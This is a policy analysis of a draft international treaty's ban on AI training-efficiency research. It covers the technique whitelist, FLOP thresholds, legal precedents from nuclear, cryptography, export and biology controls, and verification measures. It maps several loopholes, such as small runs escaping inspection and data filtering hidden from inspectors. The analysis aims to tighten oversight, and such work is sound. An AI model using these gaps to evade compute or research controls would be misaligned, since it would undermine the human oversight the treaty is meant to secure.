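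The words "any entity" would presumably cover a company that set an AI system to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. That judgement is now over a year old, and it would be better for a drafter to mention research by AI systems explicitly.

Paragraph 4 forbids the parties to assist, encourage or share prohibited research. This includes funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing such research, supplying controlled tools or chips for it, and helping people collaborate on it. The list is long because a project can be spread over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each of the three countries to be responsible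 for stopping its part.

However, the parties are states. Read literally, paragraph 4 bars a ministry from funding prohibited research but doesn't oblige the state to stop a private university from teaching it. Scher and colleagues clearly intended states to have that duty, so the article should include it.

A more serious omission is that the ban on publishing applies only to prohibited research. A team could develop a better method as controlled research, under full monitoring, and then publish it for any laboratory to use. The article also doesn't distinguish old knowledge from new. If the division prohibited work on some type of optimiser, it is unclear whether lecturers could still teach papers about it published before the agreement.

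### Who can move the boundary

Every party would send a representative to the Research Controls division. The division could interpret the categories, change them, and move the line between controlled and prohibited research. Researchers and organisations could ask it for a ruling or a change, but Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and no voting rule for the division.

Changes to the categories must follow the process in Article III, which lets the technical body propose changes needed to implement Articles IV to VII, IX and X, but not Article VIII. The omission may be a mistake, since the corresponding list in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes Article VIII. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power does extend to the boundaries of restricted research. Ordinary changes have no equally clear procedure, though Article XIV's general power to update definitions might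 cover them.

The United States and China could each veto a change to the list. Because research is legal unless restricted, a country that led in a new technique could keep it legal by blocking its addition.

### The technique whitelist

Article IV of the draft also requires training runs above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP to use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which Article II defines as a list of approved methods that the technical body maintains. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check the training code against the list before giving written approval. The technical body could also approve in advance a set of small changes for the developer to make during the run.

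With a whitelist, inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list, without judging how much it helps. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The legal consequences could be severe. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaches the Article IV limits is presumed to be aimed at creating ASI, and the whitelist is arguably one of those limits.

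A veto favours caution here, since either country could keep a new method off the list. A country could also use its veto selfishly, for instance to stop the other country's companies from using a method they had invented.

The draft includes no initial list of permitted methods and no standard for adding to it. The restriction's effect would depend heavily on how precisely the technical body described each method. An entry for "transformers" would allow most of the variations researchers have tried since 2017, while an entry for one exact design would force developers to ask permission before changing an activation function. Leading developers also use unpublished methods. To keep using one in a monitored run, a company would have to disclose it to the technical body and let inspectors from a rival country read the code.

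Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so the whitelist doesn't apply to them. Article VIII covers research at any scale, so testing a prohibited method in a small run would still be illegal, but no inspector would review the code. Most of the innovations in Barnett's study, including the transformer, would have needed less compute than that threshold, so a team might not face an inspection until it wanted to use a new method in a larger run. The whitelist therefore does more to delay the use of new methods than to prevent their discovery.

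### From the book's draft to the 2026 summary

The restriction used to be much broader. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models if it would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, which would presumably include work on a chess program built from hand-written rules. The article has no exemption for specific applications.

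Scher and colleagues narrowed the categories and added the whitelist in their November 2025 report. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* quotes the report's wording on training methods and leaves the policy unchanged. It doesn't mention the whitelist, but it is short and informal and omits many details.

| | Book's draft | November 2025 report | May 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Significant capability gains, dramatic savings in compute | Same as the report |
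| Paradigms beyond machine learning | All research | Only research that advances toward ASI or undermines verification | Not listed separately |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Whitelist | None | Applies above 10^22 FLOP | Not mentioned |
| Final say on the boundary | Majority of a 15-member council | United States and China, each with a veto | Same as the report |

The narrower wording leaves much harmless work unrestricted, especially outside machine learning. But one of the changes looks accidental. Article II of the book's draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include architectures, optimisers, data curation, data generation and ways of dividing work among chips. Scher and colleagues kept the definition, but their Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems," which Article II doesn't define. It is therefore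 unclear whether Article VIII covers improvements to data, which Ho suspects account for most of the recent gains in efficiency.

Scher and colleagues republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026. They still warn in the abstract that advances in development methods could make the agreement less effective.

### Other proposals limit compute and leave research alone

Article I of Miotti's 2023 draft defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover advances in algorithms, architectures or techniques that, for example, reduce the compute, data or time required. But the draft does not appear to forbid such improvements. Its main obligations concern AI systems above the thresholds, and it deals with better methods through a yearly review of those thresholds.

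Anthony Aguirre takes a similar approach in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit the total compute that goes into any model's output to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI cap, and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. Regulators could adjust both limits. The rest of his plan consists of compute reporting, strict liability for developers of dangerous systems, and licensing based on safety. He suggests in a note that it would be wise to forbid some kinds of AI development, such as systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but his main provisions do not ban efficiency research.

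Aguirre acknowledges that this leaves his cap vulnerable. He cites the finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year, and concedes that if the same held for the most capable systems, a compute limit would not be useful for long. At that rate, his cap would loosen almost 100-fold in five years. Unlike the MIRI draft, his limit on speed covers the gains from letting a model compute more before it answers, but more efficient methods would weaken that limit too.

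*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. As Aguirre describes it, all frontier development would go through a single international body, and outright prohibitions would replace graduated rules. An outside developer who found a better method could not legally use it to build a frontier model, but Aguirre's description includes no separate ban on looking for better methods. He would support the plan, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own.

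*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would also use a compute threshold, above which development would require oversight and audits. Of these proposals, only the two drafts from MIRI's team restrict efficiency research directly.

### Twelve small gains

Article VIII prohibits less than its drafters say it must. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, but the article covers only improvements that "would" have a significant or dramatic effect.

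Suppose researchers find twelve independent improvements in a year, each of which makes training 10% more efficient. None of them is dramatic on its own, but together they multiply effective compute by 1.1^12, or about 3.1, which matches the yearly rate that led Scher and colleagues to propose the restriction. Effective compute could therefore roughly triple every year even if a treaty enforced Article VIII perfectly.

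The real loss would probably be smaller. Separate gains don't always multiply, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they reversed several changes at once. Most of the long-run gain in pre-training also came from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which were clearly dramatic. Without the transformer, the yearly gain near the cap was 1.5× to 1.75×, about as much as four to six separate gains of 10%. If small gains alone sustained a rate of 1.5× a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap would still more than triple in three years.

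The article also doesn't specify the run size at which a saving must be dramatic. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew roughly as C^0.28, where C is the compute in the run. A new method that scaled the same way and saved 10% at 10^20 FLOP would give a gain of about 14× at 10^24. This is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and few innovations behave like the transformer. But a team working below the Monitored Threshold could honestly report an improvement as minor and later learn that it gives dramatic savings in larger runs.

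The word "would" causes a related problem because researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, and most ideas don't. A project might become illegal under the article's wording only when it succeeded, while researchers could break the rules as worded in the notes with an idea that never worked.

### Six projects

The table uses six hypothetical projects to show how much the text leaves for the Research Controls division to decide. The second column applies the article's wording, and the third applies the broader standard in the notes.

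| Project | Article VIII | Drafters' notes | Use in a run above 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimiser for language models | Restricted if the saving is dramatic | Restricted | Only after whitelisting |
| Faster attention kernel | Probably free | Restricted | Unclear whether it counts as a technique |
| Data-filtering method | Unclear | Restricted | Inspectors might miss it |
| Protein model | Exempt | Exempt | Whitelisted methods only |
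| Interpretability result that suggests a better architecture | Study free, follow-up possibly restricted | Study possibly restricted too | New architecture only after whitelisting |
| Cheaper inference for an existing model | Probably free | Probably restricted | Outside the whitelist unless it involves training |

**A new optimiser for language models.** This is plainly a method for training general-purpose systems, so the only question is whether the gain is large enough for the restriction to apply. The optimiser change that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain of a little under 2×, equal to about seven months of progress at 3× a year. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is dramatic. A 10% gain would almost certainly fall outside the restriction. Whether or not the restriction applied, developers couldn't use the optimiser in a monitored run until the technical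 body had approved it.

**A faster attention kernel.** Attention is the step in which a transformer relates words to one another, and an attention kernel is the program that carries it out on a chip. A faster kernel performs the same number of FLOP in less time, so it doesn't loosen the cap on training, but it does weaken the limit on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If better kernels raised that to three-quarters of peak speed, the run would take sixteen months.

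Whether Article VIII applies depends partly on whether "computational resources" means operations or chip time. A saving of a third is hardly dramatic by either measure. An official who wanted to restrict the project could rely on the opening sentence, which also covers research that undermines verification. But the kernel would also make existing models cheaper to run, which the draft allows.

The book's draft restricts better data filters because it includes data curation among the methods used to create frontier models. The later text drops that definition, so an official would have to decide whether choosing the data is part of a method for training. The filter's purpose wouldn't settle the question, since a technique that removes spam or private information may also improve the model.

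The whitelist might not help either. Article IV requires inspectors to check the training code, but a developer can filter the text months earlier on ordinary computers. The inspectors would have supervised access to the finished data, but they might not be able to tell how the developer had selected it.

A protein model for drug discovery is the easiest case as long as the team uses known methods, because drug discovery is an exempt application. If the team invents a new architecture that also works well on language, the exemption may no longer apply, because the research has advanced general capabilities. Work on a single application has done this before, when machine translation research produced the transformer.

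The exemption also doesn't apply to the whitelist of approved methods. The technical body can authorise special treatment for medical technology and other safe activities, including runs larger than the cap, but Article IV still limits every run above 10^22 FLOP to approved methods. The team could therefore legally invent an architecture for proteins and then have to wait for permission to train a large model with it.

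**An interpretability result that suggests a better architecture.** Suppose interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, find that part of a language model does redundant work, and the finding suggests a design that would need much less compute. The study doesn't improve any training method, so Article VIII doesn't restrict it. The article could well restrict developing the new design. Whether it would restrict publishing the finding is less clear, since a skilled reader might work out the design from it.

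Article IX would require states to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which fits this case. Article VIII, however, exempts applied research but not safety research. That is a strange gap in a treaty meant to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. The standard in the notes covers work that "might" increase capabilities, so much interpretability research could be restricted from the start.

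**Cheaper inference for an existing model.** Inference means running a trained model. Article VIII probably doesn't cover a scheme that stores and reuses intermediate results, because the scheme is a way of running a model, not a method for training one. Scher and colleagues do want to stop progress in inference algorithms, and they have some reason to. If answers cost half as much, a model can think twice as long for the same money. Reinforcement learning would also get cheaper, because the model has to produce many answers during training. An official could therefore argue that the scheme also improves training, and restrict it if the saving were dramatic.

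The answer may change if the developer reduces the compute needed for inference by training a smaller model to imitate the old one. That counts as a training run, though often one below the Monitored Threshold. Training Nvidia's Minitron 4B this way took about 10^21.4 FLOP. A developer who used an established technique wouldn't be doing restricted research and wouldn't need approval for the run.

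### Repairing the text

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, calls the earlier version a starting point and says that its drafters aren't policy experts. Some faults in the later version are easy to fix. Reusing Article II's definition in Article VIII would make clear that data curation and optimisers are covered. Article III could add Article VIII to the articles that the technical body may update. Paragraph 4 could require states to prevent private funding, teaching and publication of prohibited research.

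The word "dramatically" currently determines whether research is restricted at all, so the division cannot even monitor small improvements without first changing the definition. A drafter could instead use the word to separate the two classes, so that all research that might make general-purpose training more efficient is controlled and only research with large expected gains is prohibited. This would bring the article close to the standard in the notes without banning every small improvement. But it would achieve little unless researchers also had to submit controlled results for review before publishing them, because the twelve small gains would otherwise still reach everyone.

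A numerical test would leave less room for dispute, but it would need a fixed baseline. Suppose the division prohibited any method that, combined with those already allowed, made training more than 1.5 times as efficient as on the day the agreement took effect. The first four gains of 10% would pass, at a combined 1.46×, and the fifth would exceed the limit. If the division measured each method only against the one before it, all twelve would pass. Teams would have to measure efficiency in runs of a stated size, and probably at more than one size, to detect methods whose advantage grows with scale. They could do that only as controlled research, because they would have to develop a method before they could measure it.

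The article could exempt safety research that studies existing models and require only that safety researchers send the division any design for a more efficient network before publishing it. The division would need a deadline for replying, because otherwise it could hold up an interpretability paper indefinitely without deciding that the work was restricted.

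## Applying the precedents for secret and forbidden research

A government that wants to stop better training methods from weakening a compute cap can make the methods secret or forbid the research. Classification keeps a result from spreading but lets authorised teams use and build on it. Prohibition stops the work, so nobody has the method legally.

Suppose teams with security clearance improve algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, while outsiders, who can't read the results, manage 1.5×. After three years, sixteen unmonitored H100s could train the equivalent of a model that initially required 10^24 FLOP in 27 days with the secret methods, but would need 216 days without them. Classification therefore helps to protect the limit on small hidden clusters and slows catch-up by anyone without access.

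Secrecy does not stop the best legal model from improving, because cleared teams continue their work. A state leaving the treaty could also apply years of secret progress to all its chips at once. Only a prohibition that governments themselves obey would address this. A treaty between rivals would therefore depend mainly on prohibition, but the United States has far more experience with secrecy.

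### Nuclear weapons

The strictest American secrecy rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it, so a private person can create it by accident. Government lawyers argued in a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal that a writer's original work could be secret before any official had seen it. Violators risk prison, and the government can ask a court to stop publication.

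In March 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all his sources were unclassified. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted an injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in public sources. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without a large industry and skilled scientists, but thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys."

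According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After a newspaper published another letter, by Charles Hansen, the government dropped its case. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November. The Progressive complained in that issue that the constitutional questions remained unresolved, and no higher court has ruled on the doctrine since.

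The government had more success with a method for enriching uranium. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a laser process developed by a private Australian company, as Restricted Data. This limited who could use the process, but licensed companies kept improving it. SILEX may be the closest nuclear parallel to a training method, since more efficient enrichment makes a bomb programme easier to hide, just as more efficient training does for an illegal run.

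Some of Judge Warren's reasoning would apply to algorithms. A paper showing that a method works in large runs spares its readers many failed experiments, and under a treaty those runs would require monitored chips, much as a bomb requires an industry. But he said the most vital difference between this case and the Pentagon Papers case was that a specific statute applied here. The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. No such statute exists for AI. The executive order that governs ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so a president couldn't use it to classify a private company's optimiser.

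Congress could pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, but it would be acting after much of the knowledge had spread. In 1946 governments held most of the important nuclear knowledge, whereas AI training methods are already in textbooks, in public code and in the heads of people at competing companies in several countries. To block a paper, a judge would also have to find that publishing it threatened grave and immediate harm, which is hard to show for one of twelve papers that each save 10% of compute.

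### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application. The inventor then can't publish the invention and may not be free to use it. Inventors can claim compensation, but those who break an order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Orders last a year, and agencies can renew them. According to Scher and colleagues, agencies have issued hundreds of orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

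The Act works quietly because inventors submit their inventions to the government, but it works less well when they object in public. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had developed at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

The Act is a weak control on training methods because nobody has to apply for a patent. An AI developer can keep a method as a trade secret or publish it as a paper, and the Act doesn't apply in either case. It could catch a few efficiency patents from large companies, but this would barely hinder anyone trying to get around a cap.

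### Cryptography

Cryptography is a better comparison for efficiency research than nuclear physics, because it consists of mathematics and software that small teams can develop and businesses want to use. For most of the Cold War, government agencies did nearly all the important work in cryptography. When academics took up the field in the 1970s, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned their professional society that publishing might break arms-export rules.

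In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but open publication continued and the arrangement had little lasting effect. Because authors could ignore the review, they had few reasons to object to it, and it couldn't have stopped an important result.

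Export law had more force. Until 1996 the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treated encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued when officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel decided that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (an official ban before publication). The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in early 2000, before the court could rule.

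A law professor brought *Junger v. Daley* (2000) so that he could post encryption programs online. Another appeals court held in his case that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government has more room to regulate code than an essay, because code also makes a computer do something. The Supreme Court has never settled how far the First Amendment protects source code.

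By the time of these rulings, strong encryption was already available worldwide, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. Both pressures would be stronger for AI, because every developer wants cheaper training and some of the best public work comes from China.

Secrecy did work for a while in Britain. James Ellis, at the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea of public-key encryption by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ classified both. American academics independently published the idea in 1976 and an equivalent method in 1977, about four years after Cocks found his. A delay that long would help a treaty if the secret were a training method as important as the transformer. But this is only one example, and far more people now work on training methods than worked on ciphers in 1973.

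### Open research and export licences

Since 1985, American policy has been that university science stays open unless the government classifies it. Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), agencies should put no other restriction on publishing federally funded fundamental research, except where a statute requires one. Fundamental research here means work whose results scientists normally publish, as opposed to proprietary development. The directive is a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it. For now, it is an obstacle to controlled research, the middle category in Article VIII, because it has no category for results that are unclassified but restricted.

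The deemed-export rule applies to the private companies that NSDD-189 leaves out. If a technology is on the control list, showing it to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the company needs a licence. In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that should be controlled this way. The department asked for comments on a list that included neural networks, but in January 2020 it imposed controls on only one narrow type of AI software, for analysing satellite and aerial images.

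Export law generally exempts published information, which makes it an odd tool for a treaty. The Commerce Department could probably restrict a secret training method, but the developer could apparently escape the restriction by publishing the method. The exemption makes sense when the aim is to keep an advantage over foreign rivals, because publishing a method gives up that advantage. But under a compute cap, publication is the worst outcome because it makes the method available to everyone.

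The first American control on AI models had the same exemption. In January 2025 the Commerce Department required licences to export the parameters, or weights, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that published weights were exempt and that the rule did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or code. The rule therefore protected weights much more clearly than the methods used to produce them. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and rescinded it, including the control on weights, from 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

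Meanwhile, the administration had used export law in a new way. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, his stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

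Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, doubted the order's legal basis. Commerce had never treated a model as controlled technology, and it had advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented. A customer sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

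Commerce exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and then withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The shutdown had lasted nineteen days.

The letter covered access to finished models, but a similar letter could name a training method. It would take effect immediately and stop a company from sharing the method with its foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at American laboratories. In practice, that might come close to prohibition, at least until the company reorganised its teams. Such a letter would not affect a foreign laboratory that found the method independently.

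### Pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped research that they or their governments thought too dangerous. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes.

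Researchers largely complied, though no law required it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It relaxed the guidelines as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

Asilomar is encouraging because it slowed a promising field without police or inspectors. But the pause was short, and scientists could resume once they had suitable laboratories. A ban on efficiency research would have no predictable end, since its drafters want it to last until somebody knows how to make superintelligence safe. The biologists were also a fairly small community and most depended on public grants, whereas people who improve training methods mostly work for companies that gain directly from each improvement.

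The second pause came from the government in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH later let some projects continue, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of each risky proposal.

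President Trump's order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, went further by cutting off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran, and suspending it elsewhere until agencies had written a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order's direct means of enforcement was still control over grants. For research without federal money, Trump asked officials to propose a strategy, including new legislation if necessary.

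These pauses are the clearest American precedents for stopping research rather than keeping it secret, and they depended on a funder that the field couldn't easily replace. A similar pause on efficiency research would stop some university projects but not affect the main developers, who fund their own research. Google, for example, paid for the work that produced the transformer. Officials writing the biological rules could also name the viruses and properties they worried about, whereas Article VIII has to cover any idea that might save a lot of compute.

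Governments can also pay scientists to work on something else. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Matching the salaries at leading AI companies would be expensive, but would probably cost far less than those companies spend on chips.

### What American law would probably allow

A treaty can't give the government powers that the Constitution denies it, as a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Article VIII's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research would therefore have to survive a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

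Conditions on funding are the legally safest restrictions. The government can refuse to pay for efficiency research, attach publication rules to a grant, or impose those rules on anyone who uses a government computing cluster. It has less freedom to use a grant to control what the recipient says or does with other money. People who want access to secrets can also agree to let officials review their work before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former intelligence officer who had published a book without permission, even though the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. If Congress made clearance a condition of working on certain models, the same arrangement could cover much of the staff at the largest laboratories.

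Direct limits on publication by people who have signed no agreement would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that blocking publication in advance, known as prior restraint, is unconstitutional. A statute might survive if it covered only exact instructions for a method that officials could show would make an illegal and dangerous training run possible. A general ban on papers that "might" make training more efficient would almost certainly be struck down. Punishing authors after publication would avoid that presumption, but a court would still consider whether the law was narrow enough, and the method would already be public.

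Limits on conduct fall between these. Congress could probably require a licence to train a model above a set size, because the law would regulate the use of machines, not the ideas behind them. It might also be able to forbid specified experiments below that size. A researcher could argue that the First Amendment protects experiments because scientists use them to find out what to say, and the courts haven't clearly decided whether it does. If a court followed *Junger*, the government would have to show that the rule served a substantial interest and burdened speech no more than necessary.

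An American version of Article VIII would therefore probably forbid testing a new optimiser on a general-purpose model, but still allow researchers to work it out on paper or explain it to a class. This gap is smaller than it seems, because ideas for better training are plentiful and most fail when tested. But some tests need very little compute, as Barnett found, and one run on a few private chips would be hard to detect.

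Restrictions would also be easier to defend and obey if they were public. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption system, with secret methods of assessment. A research ban could likewise publish the size of the efficiency gains it forbids while keeping the details of known methods secret. Even that would reveal something, since a determined researcher can use a list of forbidden topics to decide where to look.

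### China's powers

The Chinese government has broader powers and faces no comparable challenge in court. Its state secrets law lets officials classify information about science and technology. The government also keeps a catalogue of controlled technologies and requires a licence to transfer listed methods abroad. In August 2020 the Ministry of Commerce added recommendation algorithms and some AI interface technology to the catalogue, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok that included its algorithm.

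Officials can also pressure researchers directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Other reports that spring described limits on foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees.

China therefore has a stronger legal basis than the United States for enforcing Article VIII at home, including the ban on publishing. So far the government has used its powers mostly to keep valuable technology and people in the country, and it has let DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish detailed accounts of efficient training. Even if it wanted to keep such methods from foreigners, it would have no particular reason to stop Chinese laboratories from using them.

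Chinese negotiators could doubt an American promise to stop publication because a judge might strike it down. American negotiators could doubt that the research in China had stopped, since a state able to silence its researchers could end publication while the work continued.

### Proposals to classify AI research

The best-known claim that American officials considered classifying AI comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. On Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he described meetings with the Biden administration that spring. According to Andreessen, when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics, officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

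TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) repeated his account of the meetings but noted that others present might remember them differently. Later support for his account is weak. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, endorsed it in March 2026. But Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, and the clip he endorsed was about start-ups.

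The denial is no stronger, since the objection by the head of OpenAI in All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration* is about whether officials wanted to favour a few large companies. It seems quite likely that somebody made a remark of this kind, but nothing in the public record shows that it was ever a policy. The remark also exaggerates the history, since the Atomic Energy Act restricted weapons design and the production of nuclear materials while most of nuclear physics stayed open.

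Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading laboratories were failing to protect methods that would matter as much as their chips, and he expected that a core team of a few hundred researchers would eventually work in a secure government facility. His aim was to keep the United States ahead of China while it built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy for the opposite purpose. A treaty that borrowed Aschenbrenner's security measures would also have to ban the work inside the facility, or the cleared team would continue it.

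The government's 2026 measures concern finished models. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set up a voluntary review in which developers give an NSA-led group access to new models for up to thirty days before release. Semafor reported that the administration told companies it would not publish the review framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described the export order against Anthropic as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories. Officials could use such reviews to learn how a company trains its models, but neither the export order nor the review process classified a training method or barred anyone from publishing one.

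### What the companies already keep secret

Companies have done more than governments to keep training methods from spreading. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. That August, OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss models, which let anyone study their architecture, but it withheld the training data and most of the training methods.

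The law supports this kind of secrecy. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential AI technology to benefit companies in China. But trade-secret law protects only what an owner wants to keep secret. It can't stop the owner from publishing or a competitor from making the same discovery, and employees who change jobs take much of their general knowledge with them.

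Under a cap, commercial secrecy works like classification, except that the company decides who has access. The company's own models improve at the full rate while others fall behind, though by less than the company might hope. One of the best recent efficiency gains came from outside the large laboratories. In late 2024, Keller Jordan and other participants in the NanoGPT speedrun developed an optimiser called Muon and published it freely. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as the standard optimiser to reach the same loss. By July, Moonshot had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

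The Muon optimiser went from a programming contest to use in one of the largest open models in about nine months. Every step was public, so secrecy at OpenAI or Google could not have slowed it. An American order classifying the optimiser would have come too late once the code was online. Stopping Muon would have required a government to forbid a hobbyist experiment on eight chips before anyone knew it would work, and China to forbid Moonshot from scaling it up.

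## Verifying that restricted research is not being done

The Muon optimiser became widely known because its inventors published it. Under a research ban, someone who found a similar method would have good reason to keep it secret, and rival governments would need other ways to find out. Scher and colleagues deal with this problem mainly in Article IX of their draft. In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of measures as a "kitchen sink approach."

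### What Article IX requires

Article IX first requires every state to create or designate a domestic enforcement agency. The agency must stay in contact with researchers working close to restricted topics so that they know the limits. It punishes violations, with penalties proportionate to the offence but heavy enough to deter, and the state passes any laws this requires. The agency must also run a secure system for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident. These duties repeat the book's *Article IX* almost word for word.

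The agency must share each report with the Research Controls division, where every party has a representative, and Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If an American researcher accidentally discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, reporting the method would also give it to the Chinese government. A government that expected the treaty to collapse would be tempted to keep such a discovery secret. Drafters could let the agency report what a method achieves and seal the details, but the other side would then have to trust the description.

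Article IX suggests three methods for checks across borders. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, and a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The Research Controls division could track where those people work. The two countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to develop frontier models. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

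These methods aren't binding yet, because the article provides only that the mechanisms "could include" them. A state would have to accept them only after the division had adopted them, and the United States or China could veto their adoption. The article doesn't define a high-risk organisation, specify what the auditors may see or require a researcher to attend an interview. Letting the home government oversee an interview makes it harder for a researcher to inform on that government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety for interviews, which it rates as highly feasible within a year.

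### Whistleblowers, inspections and code checks

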